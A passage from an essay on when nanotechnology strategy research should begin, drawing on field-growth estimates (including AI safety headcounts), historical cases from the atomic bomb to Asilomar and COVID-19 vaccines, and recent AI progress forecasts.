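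COVID-19 is a closer analogy to a technology that suddenly matters. Nobody was studying the disease before 2020, and few people studied coronaviruses. The first papers appeared in January, and by May, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about COVID-19. The scientists who wrote them had moved far from their earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82. It was too early to count citations, so the team looked at which journals had accepted the papers. COVID papers generally appeared in more influential journals than other papers because the subject was so important. But the penalty for pivoting was steep enough that the 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in less influential journals than non-COVID papers by people who had stayed closer to their earlier work. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact, but they did not remove the penalty.

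The study is a limited guide to strategy research. Citations are not the same as usefulness, and a memo that persuades a minister may never be cited. The team did find similar declines in more practical measures. Papers with the largest pivots were 43% less likely to be cited in a patent, and investors valued the patents with the largest pivots 29% lower. But nobody has measured anything like this for policy advice.

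The study also doesn't show how many years the penalty lasts. It scores each paper separately, and Hill and colleagues leave open whether researchers should persist after a failed pivot. Because the measure covers only the previous three years, someone who settles in a new subject soon stops counting as a newcomer. Many scientists did change subjects within months, and some of their less cited work may still have helped hospitals or governments. Nanotechnology strategy has so few researchers that work newcomers don't take on will usually not get done.

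### How fast AI safety has grown

AI safety, the effort to prevent disasters caused by AI, is a small field that has had to grow under pressure. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people doing other work such as policy. Three years later, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he counted about 600 technical researchers and 500 others. The total grew from about 400 to 1,100, or about 40% a year.

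The true rate was probably lower, because the first count missed people. That count was also uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reworked McAleese's figures with small changes and got a 90% range of 110 to 552 for technical researchers alone. By 2025 McAleese had also found more organisations. Those on his 2025 lists that already existed in 2022 add up to about 680 people, which would make the growth only 17% a year. But that total is too high for 2022, because it counts each organisation at its 2025 size. The true rate is probably between 17% and 40%. McAleese's own curves, fitted to the years since 2010, give 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest.

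A commenter noticed that he had revised all his past figures upwards and suggested that the 2025 count might also be 50–100% too low. If he misses the same share of people every time, the undercount hardly affects the growth rate.

AI became famous during those three years, so the field did not lack public attention. Training does not seem to have been very slow either. MATS, a programme that places newcomers with experienced researchers, lasts about three months, and some participants stay longer. But most participants arrive with technical skills, and the programme needs mentors who already know the field.

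Individual organisations grew much faster than the field. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, accounts for 75 of the people in the 2025 count. A government can evidently build a team of that size in two years, at least when it can hire from an existing field.

### From three people to a hundred

Nanotechnology strategy has no such field to draw on. If a field has *n* people, needs *N* and grows at a yearly rate *g*, the time it takes is

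t = ln(N/n) / ln(1 + g)

For a target of 100 people, this gives:

| People at the start | 17% a year | 40% a year | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 years | 13.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 22 years | 10.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 12 | 13.5 years | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |

Hanson advised building a field just before people need it. For a field that starts with three people and grows 40% a year, that means starting ten years ahead. But in the earlier example, when the technology arrived early, the warning averaged just under seven years.

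A tiny field grows slowly in absolute numbers because it has so few teachers. Six newcomers who each need a quarter of an experienced person's time would take up half the time of a field of three, but only a twentieth of the time of a field of thirty. If training takes two years and experienced people spend half their time on it, each can train two newcomers at once, so the field triples every two years and grows from 3 people to 100 in about six and a half years. If training takes four years, the same growth takes almost thirteen.

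The field may not need a hundred researchers. In the serial-work example, 13 fully trained people were enough to finish within seven years if early researchers had already done the first steps. Suppose instead that the field has three people when the signs appear and grows by 40% a year. The remaining serial work takes three years, and in the four years after that the field can do about 58 person-years of work, slightly more than the 52 that the parallel work requires. A field that starts with one person and grows at the same rate can do fewer than 20, and one that starts with three but grows by 17% a year can do about 25. These totals count newcomers as fully productive, so even the first field might not finish in time.

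At 40% annual growth, having a core of three experienced people instead of one when the signs appear saves a little over three years. A funder would have to pay the two extra salaries throughout the wait, which could last decades.

Even a single researcher is hard to keep. Snodin, who now goes by Benedict Bruckamp, has left nanotechnology strategy and leads work on testing AI models at SaferAI, a non-profit. If signs of progress appeared tomorrow, he would be an obvious person to ask for help. A former researcher willing to come back and teach for six months could be nearly as useful as a permanent one and would cost far less, provided the subject had not changed too much in the meantime.

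### Could outsiders fill the field in a year or two?

Someone who favours waiting could answer that a field can grow by drawing in people from outside. If nanofactories suddenly looked close, governments would pay well, the news would attract talented people, and specialists from neighbouring subjects would move into the field.

In a 2021 project with Megan Kinniment, Snodin studied the history of ten academic fields that aim to develop a technology, to find when each became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and people without relying on a few supporters. Eight of the ten did, a median of 18 years after the first deliberate work. Quantum computing grew quickly after a breakthrough. In 1993 it was a small theoretical subject that could easily have faded away. The next year, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently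 and so break widely used codes. By 1996 American government agencies were organising workshops and asking for research proposals, and Snodin and Kinniment judged that the field was self-sustaining by then.

The median of 18 years is a poor guide to how long a rushed effort would take, since it includes long periods when hardly anyone was interested. Quantum computing is the better comparison and supports the case for waiting, but Shor had given physicists a definite result to build on, and much of what they already knew was directly useful. Strategy researchers who turned to nanotechnology in a hurry would find a few dozen articles of uneven quality and no agreement on which questions matter most. APM was one of the two fields in the study that never became self-sustaining.

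Higher pay would bring in applicants and persuade some specialists to leave their jobs. Money could also pay for teaching, such as a chemist tutoring policy analysts for a few months. But higher pay would not make anyone learn much faster, and it would probably attract people who cared little about the subject, so the few experienced researchers would spend more time choosing among candidates.

Recruiting specialists from neighbouring fields looks like the best way to bring researchers up to speed quickly. Snodin expects methods and findings to carry over between nanotechnology strategy, AI governance and biosecurity, and Hill and colleagues recommend that organisations hire people who already have the relevant expertise instead of redirecting their existing staff. An arms-control lawyer would need little retraining to draft inspection rules for nanofactories, as long as somebody could tell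 her what the machines do and what inspectors could see. With a few people who can answer such questions, a field could probably put dozens of specialists to good use within a year or two. Without them, the specialists would first have to work out which questions to ask, and extra people speed up that part of the work least.

Researchers in neighbouring fields also have to be available. AI governance is the most obvious place to recruit, since several hundred people there already do this kind of research. But one of the likelier ways for nanotechnology to arrive early is for AI to speed up the science, and those people would then have urgent work of their own.

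## What do past technologies show about starting early or late?

The estimates of serial work and training time have relied heavily on invented numbers, but we can get some real ones from past technologies. Four useful cases are nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, the COVID-19 vaccines, and molecular manufacturing (the older name for APM). For each, it helps to know when signs of progress appeared, when people began to think seriously about strategy, how long the main ideas took, and whether starting earlier would have helped.

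### Szilard and the bomb before Hiroshima

Leo Szilard started before any progress was visible. In London in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that Szilard quickly saw that a chain reaction could power a bomb, partly because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and in 1936 he gave it to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret.

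The patent achieved very little. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard had hoped to persuade the British authorities to fund research. They weren't interested, and there was little research to fund. The patent assumed a nuclear reaction that nobody had observed, and Szilard had the wrong kind of reaction in mind. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea would work.

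But Szilard's five years of thinking prepared him for the news of fission in January 1939, though they gave him hardly any lead in physics. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, and that Szilard was slow to contact the others because he had a bad cold. He was further ahead in strategy, because he already believed that results of this kind should stay secret. He began asking physicists to withhold them while Fermi and others still thought a bomb too speculative to worry about.

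Szilard's campaign failed to stop Joliot-Curie from publishing, but it had some successes. Fermi kept quiet about how well graphite worked in reactors. The Germans measured this inaccurately and came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce and easy to attack. In 1940 Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on how to make plutonium. *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that he probably slowed the German project in expectation. Any delay may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

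Szilard's early start therefore cost almost nothing and did a little good, nearly all of it because he was ready when the sign came.

Other people had strategic ideas soon after the discovery of fission. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote the memorandum that launched the British bomb project. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best answer to a German bomb was to threaten retaliation with a similar one. This is the basic idea of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer for it.

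Hardly anyone developed the idea during the war. When Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, briefed President Roosevelt on the British work in 1941, Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because the politicians spent very little time on the subject and the scientists had many of the best ideas. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the plan out of hand.

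In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, urged the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before using it on Japan. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years later. They also saw that owning more bombs than an enemy would not protect a country from a surprise attack.

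The Franck Report of June 1945 was less accurate on the details. It said that in ten years a bomb might be as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, with larger ones possible. The Nagasaki bomb was about that powerful two months later, and an American test in 1954 was about 750 times as powerful. The report also suggested that as long as bombs were scarce, the United States could protect itself by spreading out its factories and city-dwellers until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. Hydrogen bombs made that plan useless within a decade. The general claims held up much better than the specific plan, as one would expect from Ord's idea of nearsightedness.

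The Franck committee finished its report eight weeks before Hiroshima. The report was still secret in January 1946, when a committee member asked the army to release it, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. If the scientists had been free to start in 1942, officials would have had three years to consider a demonstration and an agreement with the Soviet Union. They might not have listened, though, since Bohr met with both Roosevelt and Churchill a year before the bomb was ready and failed to persuade them.

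### Why nuclear strategy took until 1961

The first main idea of post-war nuclear strategy took only a few months to develop. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, published a paper on it in the autumn of 1945 and expanded it in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He argued that armed forces had existed to win wars and would now have to prevent them. To prevent wars, a country needed weapons that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. Decades later, Brodie wrote in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* that any reflective observer at the time would have found these points "more or less self-evident".

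The next idea became widely known in 1959 through *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research organisation funded largely by the US Air Force. He argued that deterrence should be judged by how many bombers or missiles would survive an enemy's first strike, rather than by how many each side had, as people had been doing. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 97% of one country's 1,000 bombers, which sit on open airfields, but only 20% of another's 200, which are in shelters. The first country could retaliate with 30 bombers and the second with 160.

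In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin applied this to both sides. If each country's weapons can survive an attack, neither has to fire first for fear of losing them. The United States therefore had a reason to want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack too. Enemies could cooperate to make war less likely, and arms control did not always require fewer weapons.

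Schelling and Halperin needed Wohlstetter's point, and Wohlstetter needed Brodie's, so the work had to be done in sequence. But it took only about seven of the fifteen years, close to the eight years of serial work in the earlier example. Brodie took less than a year. Wohlstetter's first big study at RAND, on where to base bombers, ran from 1951 to 1954. Schelling, Halperin and others worked on surprise attack and arms control for about three years from 1958. The sequence probably needed even less time, because Brodie had written in 1946 that the retaliatory force would need extraordinary protection, and somebody could have started on the details then. One speaker recalled in an interview for WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that early statements about deterrence were very general and not tied to an ability to strike second.

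Part of the delay came from a shortage of people. Brodie wrote that few other civilians were interested in military strategy in 1945, and that many intelligent people doubted whether military policy still mattered (the latter remark is reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*). Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, describes strategy as a profession that grew up in the 1950s, with Brodie as its first member. Wohlstetter had trained as a mathematical logician and joined RAND in 1951. Schelling was an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan, and Halperin was seven when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. By 1966, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate* described an enormous literature and a growing number of institutes.

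The strategists also needed real weapons to think about. Until 1949 no other country had an atomic bomb that could destroy American bombers, and Brodie calls these years "a period of grace". Wohlstetter's calculations depended on where the bases were, what Soviet aircraft could reach and what shelters would cost. The answers also kept changing. His group recommended concrete shelters for bombers, which the Air Force rejected, and soon afterwards there were missiles that could be based underground or in submarines. Anyone who had worked out in 1946 how to protect the bombers would have had to redo the work at least once.

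The fifteen years seem to be due more to the shortage of people and the absence of Soviet weapons than to the length of the chain. If nanotechnology is similar, a few good researchers could work out the main concepts in several years, but much of the detailed analysis would have to wait for real machines.

It is hard to show that the delay did damage. The Soviet Union never attacked the vulnerable bombers, and Brodie thought the balance between the two countries had never been delicate. A late start probably mattered more for international control of the bomb. Scientists and officials began to explore the options in 1944 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Early in 1946, a small American panel that included Oppenheimer took about two months to write a detailed plan for an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and most dangerous nuclear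 plants. The Soviet Union would not accept the version that reached the United Nations, and it had its own bomb three years later.

The panel's speed supports waiting, but by the time it reported, the United States had used the bomb and Stalin had ordered work on a Soviet one. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical plans for control can win broad support, though that support can be "tenuous and cynical". An earlier plan might also have been refused, but it would have reached both governments when they had less to give up.

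### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA, a technique that joins DNA from different organisms, is the strongest case for waiting. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli* next. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg called off that step after talking to colleagues.

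In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. They wrote in their letter that nobody had yet established a hazard, but that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered" (keynote talk published by the National Institutes of Health, 2022).

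In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and they all did. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that would let the work resume. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, three years after Boyer's talk.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) looked for earlier groundwork and found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that he knew of nobody who had predicted such efficient methods. He said the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were fully occupied with what was already possible.

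Several things made this speed possible, and the moratorium was probably the most important. The biologists stopped the experiments that worried them until they had agreed on rules, so they did not face a fixed deadline as the researchers doing the earlier calculations had.

They also kept the question narrow, asking which precautions each kind of experiment needed and deliberately leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Baltimore and Berg both think the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Nobody had to train a new field, since the people doing the experiments already understood them and wrote the rules themselves. There were few of these researchers, and most depended on funding from the NIH, which required them to follow the guidelines to receive it.

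Fear of regulation and legal liability also helped. Many scientists expected Congress to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last night at Asilomar, law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might be liable if the research hurt somebody. Grace found wide agreement that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

They had some earlier work to draw on. Biologists had held a smaller meeting at Asilomar about a year and a half earlier on the dangers of tumour viruses, and much had already been written about the ethics of genetic engineering. But by 1975 laboratories had barely dealt with the hazards of natural organisms, so there was no finished set of rules to copy.

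Nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The scientists had relied partly on weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but the bacteria proved hardier than expected. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month. Precautions that halve the escape rate would halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but if it destroys civilisation, they would delay the destruction by about a month.

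The rules also left a large gap. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, observes that the Asilomar approach basically equated safety with containment. That does not help with organisms meant for release, such as genetically modified crops, and the anniversary meeting was still discussing how to handle them. A late start was enough to deal with the immediate problem, but not with the later problem of deliberate release.

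Scientists have rarely managed to repeat the Asilomar process. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two cases in which researchers paused their work while they met to sort out the issues, and a few other possible cases. A similar attempt for stem cells failed, apparently because people disagreed about ethics rather than science.

Advanced nanotechnology would probably be harder to pause. The Canadian government funded less than a fifth of the project at CBN, the Ottawa company building with single atoms, so it has less control than the NIH had over biologists. Weapons would also be a main subject of any agreement on nanofactories, whereas the biologists set them aside. A pause might still work early on, while only a few groups can do the experiments and none is close to a product.

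### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines seem to be another success for a late start. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Within days, the NIH and the American company Moderna had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome was published.

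The groundwork took much longer. Both vaccines use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin showed that messenger RNA injected into a mouse's muscle would produce proteins there. The injected RNA also tended to cause inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of its chemical building blocks largely prevented this. Other researchers spent years developing the tiny fatty particles that protect the RNA and carry it into cells, and in 2018 American regulators approved the first drug that used them.

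The designers also had to know which piece of the virus to use. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and the best antibodies recognise its shape before entry. Scientists studied the spike after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the appearance of MERS, a related disease, in 2012. In 2017 a team that included Barney Graham of the NIH and Jason McLellan, then at Dartmouth College, reported that replacing two of the protein's amino acids would hold it in that shape. In January 2020 the designers could make the same change to the new virus's spike almost immediately.

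The emergency effort was mostly testing and production. Companies ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and governments paid the companies to make doses before the results were in. Money shortened this work a great deal because much of it could be done in parallel. For example, factories could start up during the trials, and larger trials produced results sooner.

SARS gives a rough idea of how much time the groundwork saved. The NIH took about 20 months to get from the virus's genome to a first trial in people in its 2003 effort, but only about two months for COVID-19 in 2020. Still, it was possible to get a vaccine within a year without the early work. The Chinese company Sinopharm had one by December 2020 using killed virus, a much older method. In trials, it prevented a little under 80% of symptomatic cases, compared with about 95% for the two messenger RNA vaccines, though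 the trials took place in different countries and are not strictly comparable.

Nobody had worked on this particular virus before 2020, but the groundwork was useful because it applied to a whole family of viruses, and the delivery method applied to many other diseases. This breadth partly avoided the problem of nearsightedness, since researchers did not need to guess which threat would come next. The closest equivalent in nanotechnology strategy would be research on how to inspect or restrict small, powerful machines in general, which would be useful even if the first nanofactories looked nothing like Drexler's.

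Interest in the groundwork also faded when the danger seemed to pass. Peter Hotez's team in Texas developed a vaccine against SARS and had it manufactured by 2016, but could not find the money to test it in people. Funders who wait for signs before paying for research may also stop paying when the signs go away.

All of this research was technical. One strategic question was who would get the doses, and an early warning about it did surprisingly little good. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, rich countries bought up most of the vaccine supply in advance. Yet COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, did not exist until April 2020, and it had to raise money while rich countries were signing contracts with manufacturers. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Negotiators could have drafted a better agreement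 beforehand, but the main difficulty was that governments wanted to vaccinate their own citizens first, and more research would not have changed that.

### Two decades of work on molecular manufacturing

People interested in molecular manufacturing began planning for it decades before any progress was visible. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* appeared, to prepare the world for the technology. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in 2002. Both groups were responding to a theoretical argument rather than to laboratory progress.

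Foresight's best-known policy work is a set of safety guidelines that began at a 1999 workshop and was partly modeled on the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. Under the guidelines, developers should not build self-copying machines that could survive in the wild. They could prevent this, for example, by making the machines depend on a fuel or component that does not occur in nature. CRN published a list of thirty studies it considered essential, and proposed that an international body control the technology and let people use only restricted nanofactories. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler explained in a physics journal why a factory would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines.

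Phoenix analyzed military risks as well as grey goo. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he says that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month, so a country with a lead could build up new weapons very fast. Weapons would also change so quickly that neither side could be sure its threat to retaliate would still work, which is the problem Wohlstetter had identified with bombers.

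By then Phoenix had reversed his position. He now thought it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology gradually and in public than for a government to develop it in secret. He also wanted a group of experts to check his analysis and other people's. Neither he nor his colleagues had received such a review in more than a decade of work. A government that had followed his original advice would have been committed to a policy he no longer believed in.

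Most of the public argument was about whether the machines could work. In 2001 Richard Smalley, the chemist who became Drexler's best-known critic, argued in *Scientific American* that a machine that placed atoms one by one would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the site. He said there would be no room for the fingers, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without them. In a 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler said that his factories would use machinery to bring molecules together, without enzymes or water, and Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children.

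Open Philanthropy reports Drexler's view that critics, including Smalley, misunderstood his work. In CBN's recent experiments, carbon pairs usually detached from the tool and stayed on the silicon, which partly answers the objection that atoms would stick to the tool, at least for one reaction. The experiments don't show that a machine could make a wide range of products.

Phoenix says that scientists who worked on APM began to run into career problems in the mid-1990s. He blames doubts about its feasibility, and also leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry, who feared that talk of dangers would make politicians cut their funding. If he is right, early warnings helped drive away the scientists who could have corrected the strategists' mistakes. The warnings may also have slowed the technology, which Snodin would probably regard as a benefit.

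In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin says he thinks "a lot of the public work" was low quality and falls well short of covering the important questions. In 2022 he knew of no recent strategy work by CRN, and he guessed that Foresight had the equivalent of 0.2 to 0.6 full-time staff working on it. He also warns that researchers who bring badly thought-out ideas to policymakers may make them less willing to listen later.

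The early work mostly failed to change policy, since no government adopted its main proposals. Some of it was premature. The guidelines concentrated on machines that the technology turned out not to need, and CRN's advice was too urgent because it expected nanofactories by about 2020. But some of the work is still usable, including the idea of a fixed factory that can make only approved products and the concern about arms races between countries that have such factories. Open Philanthropy drew on interviews with both Drexler and Phoenix for its investigation. A newcomer today can begin with a defined technology and a list of its likely effects, which covers a good part of the first two steps in the illustrative chain for nanotechnology strategy.

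That is a poor result for two decades of effort. A later start would not necessarily have been better, because the same people might have made the same mistakes in 2015. They lacked regular criticism from chemists, arms-control specialists and officials. The biologists at Asilomar had scientific criticism from the beginning because they were themselves the scientists.

### What four cases can show

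Four cases are enough to disprove a general rule that starting earlier always works better. The scientists at Asilomar started late, with no groundwork on recombinant DNA, and still wrote rules in time. Work on the Foresight guidelines began very early, but much of it addressed the wrong danger.

These four cases cannot show how often starting early or late turns out well. If late starts went badly half the time, four late starts in a row would still go well about 6% of the time, and only some of these four are late starts. The cases are also not a random sample, because historians mostly write about technologies that arrived and dangers that became famous. They seldom write about people who prepared for something that never came, or about a technology that did harm because nobody was studying it.

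AI Impacts has begun a list of people, including Szilard, who may have acted on a danger many years in advance. So far it has assessed only how well each case fits that description, not whether the action succeeded. Judging success means guessing what would have happened otherwise, even for well-documented cases. Historians have studied the atomic bomb for eighty years and still disagree about how much difference Szilard made.

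## How has AI changed the case for waiting?

People who disagreed about when to prepare for AI also said when they expected it to arrive, which allows a test that the older cases do not. AI may also change whether strategy research on other technologies should wait. If AI speeds up their development, there will be less warning, but AI may also be able to do some of the research that people put off.

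### What became of the forecasts

Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project drew on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. Ord advised people to spend the next ten years mainly on growth, training and choosing a direction, and to leave most research on particular risks to the decades after that.

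In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had earlier made a calculation using AI researchers' own estimates of their progress. He also thought the current AI boom resembled previous ones, whose demonstrations had impressed people just as much. He expected concrete signs of any problem to appear in time to deal with it.

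The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best systems had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

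These are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that the people timed knew no more about each task than a new employee would. The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

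AI's performance on real work is further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data OpenAI and Google had released on AI's performance inside the two companies. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those AI could handle with 80% success at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google.

Human-level AI, as the survey defined it, has not arrived, so the 2040 date could still be about right. But few people who follow the subject closely would now plan around that date, and Hanson's estimate of a century is very hard to defend.

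Hanson was largely right about how progress would come. He expected many small steps instead of a few big jumps, and METR's measurements show fairly steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete. But he misjudged how far there was left to go. Steady progress rules out an early arrival only if people know that distance, and he relied on the judgement of experienced researchers, who had said they were not close. At the current rate, AI would go from tasks that take people an hour to tasks that take them a full working year in a little over three years.

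### Public progress and short warning

Most of this progress happened in public. Anyone could try the models, and METR published its measurements. Specialists still had trouble interpreting it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. She doubted her forecast within two months even though she had good data and was looking less than a year ahead. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

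The AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting very fast progress, also underestimated how fast AI would advance. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that 2027 would probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather keep them than a team of the world's best human researchers. Until then, even the group member with the earliest forecast had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

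They changed their minds because of a METR study of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940 for a similar reason. In both cases outsiders could see that something was happening, but they lost access to the details just as those details began to matter most.

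If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the world will have had about eight years of warning counting from 2019, when the best language models were barely coherent, or four counting from early 2023, when they could answer questions fluently on almost any subject. A field of three people growing at 40% a year would need about ten years to reach a hundred, which is longer than either period. AI safety was in a better position because it already had several hundred people by 2022, many of whom had joined when human-level AI still seemed decades away.

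Advanced nanotechnology may well give more warning than AI did. AI companies could sell products at almost every stage to fund the next, whereas the first steps towards atomically precise manufacturing (APM) have few commercial uses. AI is also a single case, and people are discussing it because it moved quickly. Still, AI shows that a technology can develop publicly, without any great leap, and leave less time than sensible people had planned for.

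In 2026 an editor at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, reposted Ord's essay and asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly since then, or should have put more into money, influence, general skills and its own growth, as Ord had suggested. One reader answered that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle big problems, and that other work had drawn effort away from growth several times. Another thought that people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the discussion.

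Ord's advice has held up in one respect. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, so anyone doing detailed safety research in 2014 would have had to guess what the systems would look like. His schedule has held up less well. He expected 25 to 35 years and set aside ten of them for growth and direction, but if the critical point comes in 2027, only thirteen years were available.

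### A century of progress in ten years

AI could also shorten the warning before other technologies arrive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher on the long-term future, argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They list nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that might arrive in that time.

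Their argument starts from growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used to train the largest AI models has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements made after training add roughly another factor of three. While AI does only a small part of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at a rate closer to AI's.

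More effort does not bring progress in proportion, because researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ, which measures how much extra researchers help, at 0.75, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. To make progress ten times as fast straight away, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up that speed as ideas get harder to find, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold over ten years. Their cautious projection for AI is a ten-million-fold increase, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress.

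The result depends a good deal on λ, which averaged only about 0.2 in the studies that Sequeira and Neves combined. With that figure, and β lowered so that the model still fits past growth, the same ten-million-fold increase gives about sixty years of progress in ten years. That is well short of three hundred, but it would still cut fifteen years of warning to two or three.

To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Because people would not think or negotiate any faster, it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its normal speed.

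### Faster software and faster laboratories

The evidence that AI speeds up research is strongest for software, especially AI itself. A nanofactory is a physical object, and building one will require a great many experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and slow steps such as drug trials will hold research back, but give several reasons to think progress will still be very fast.

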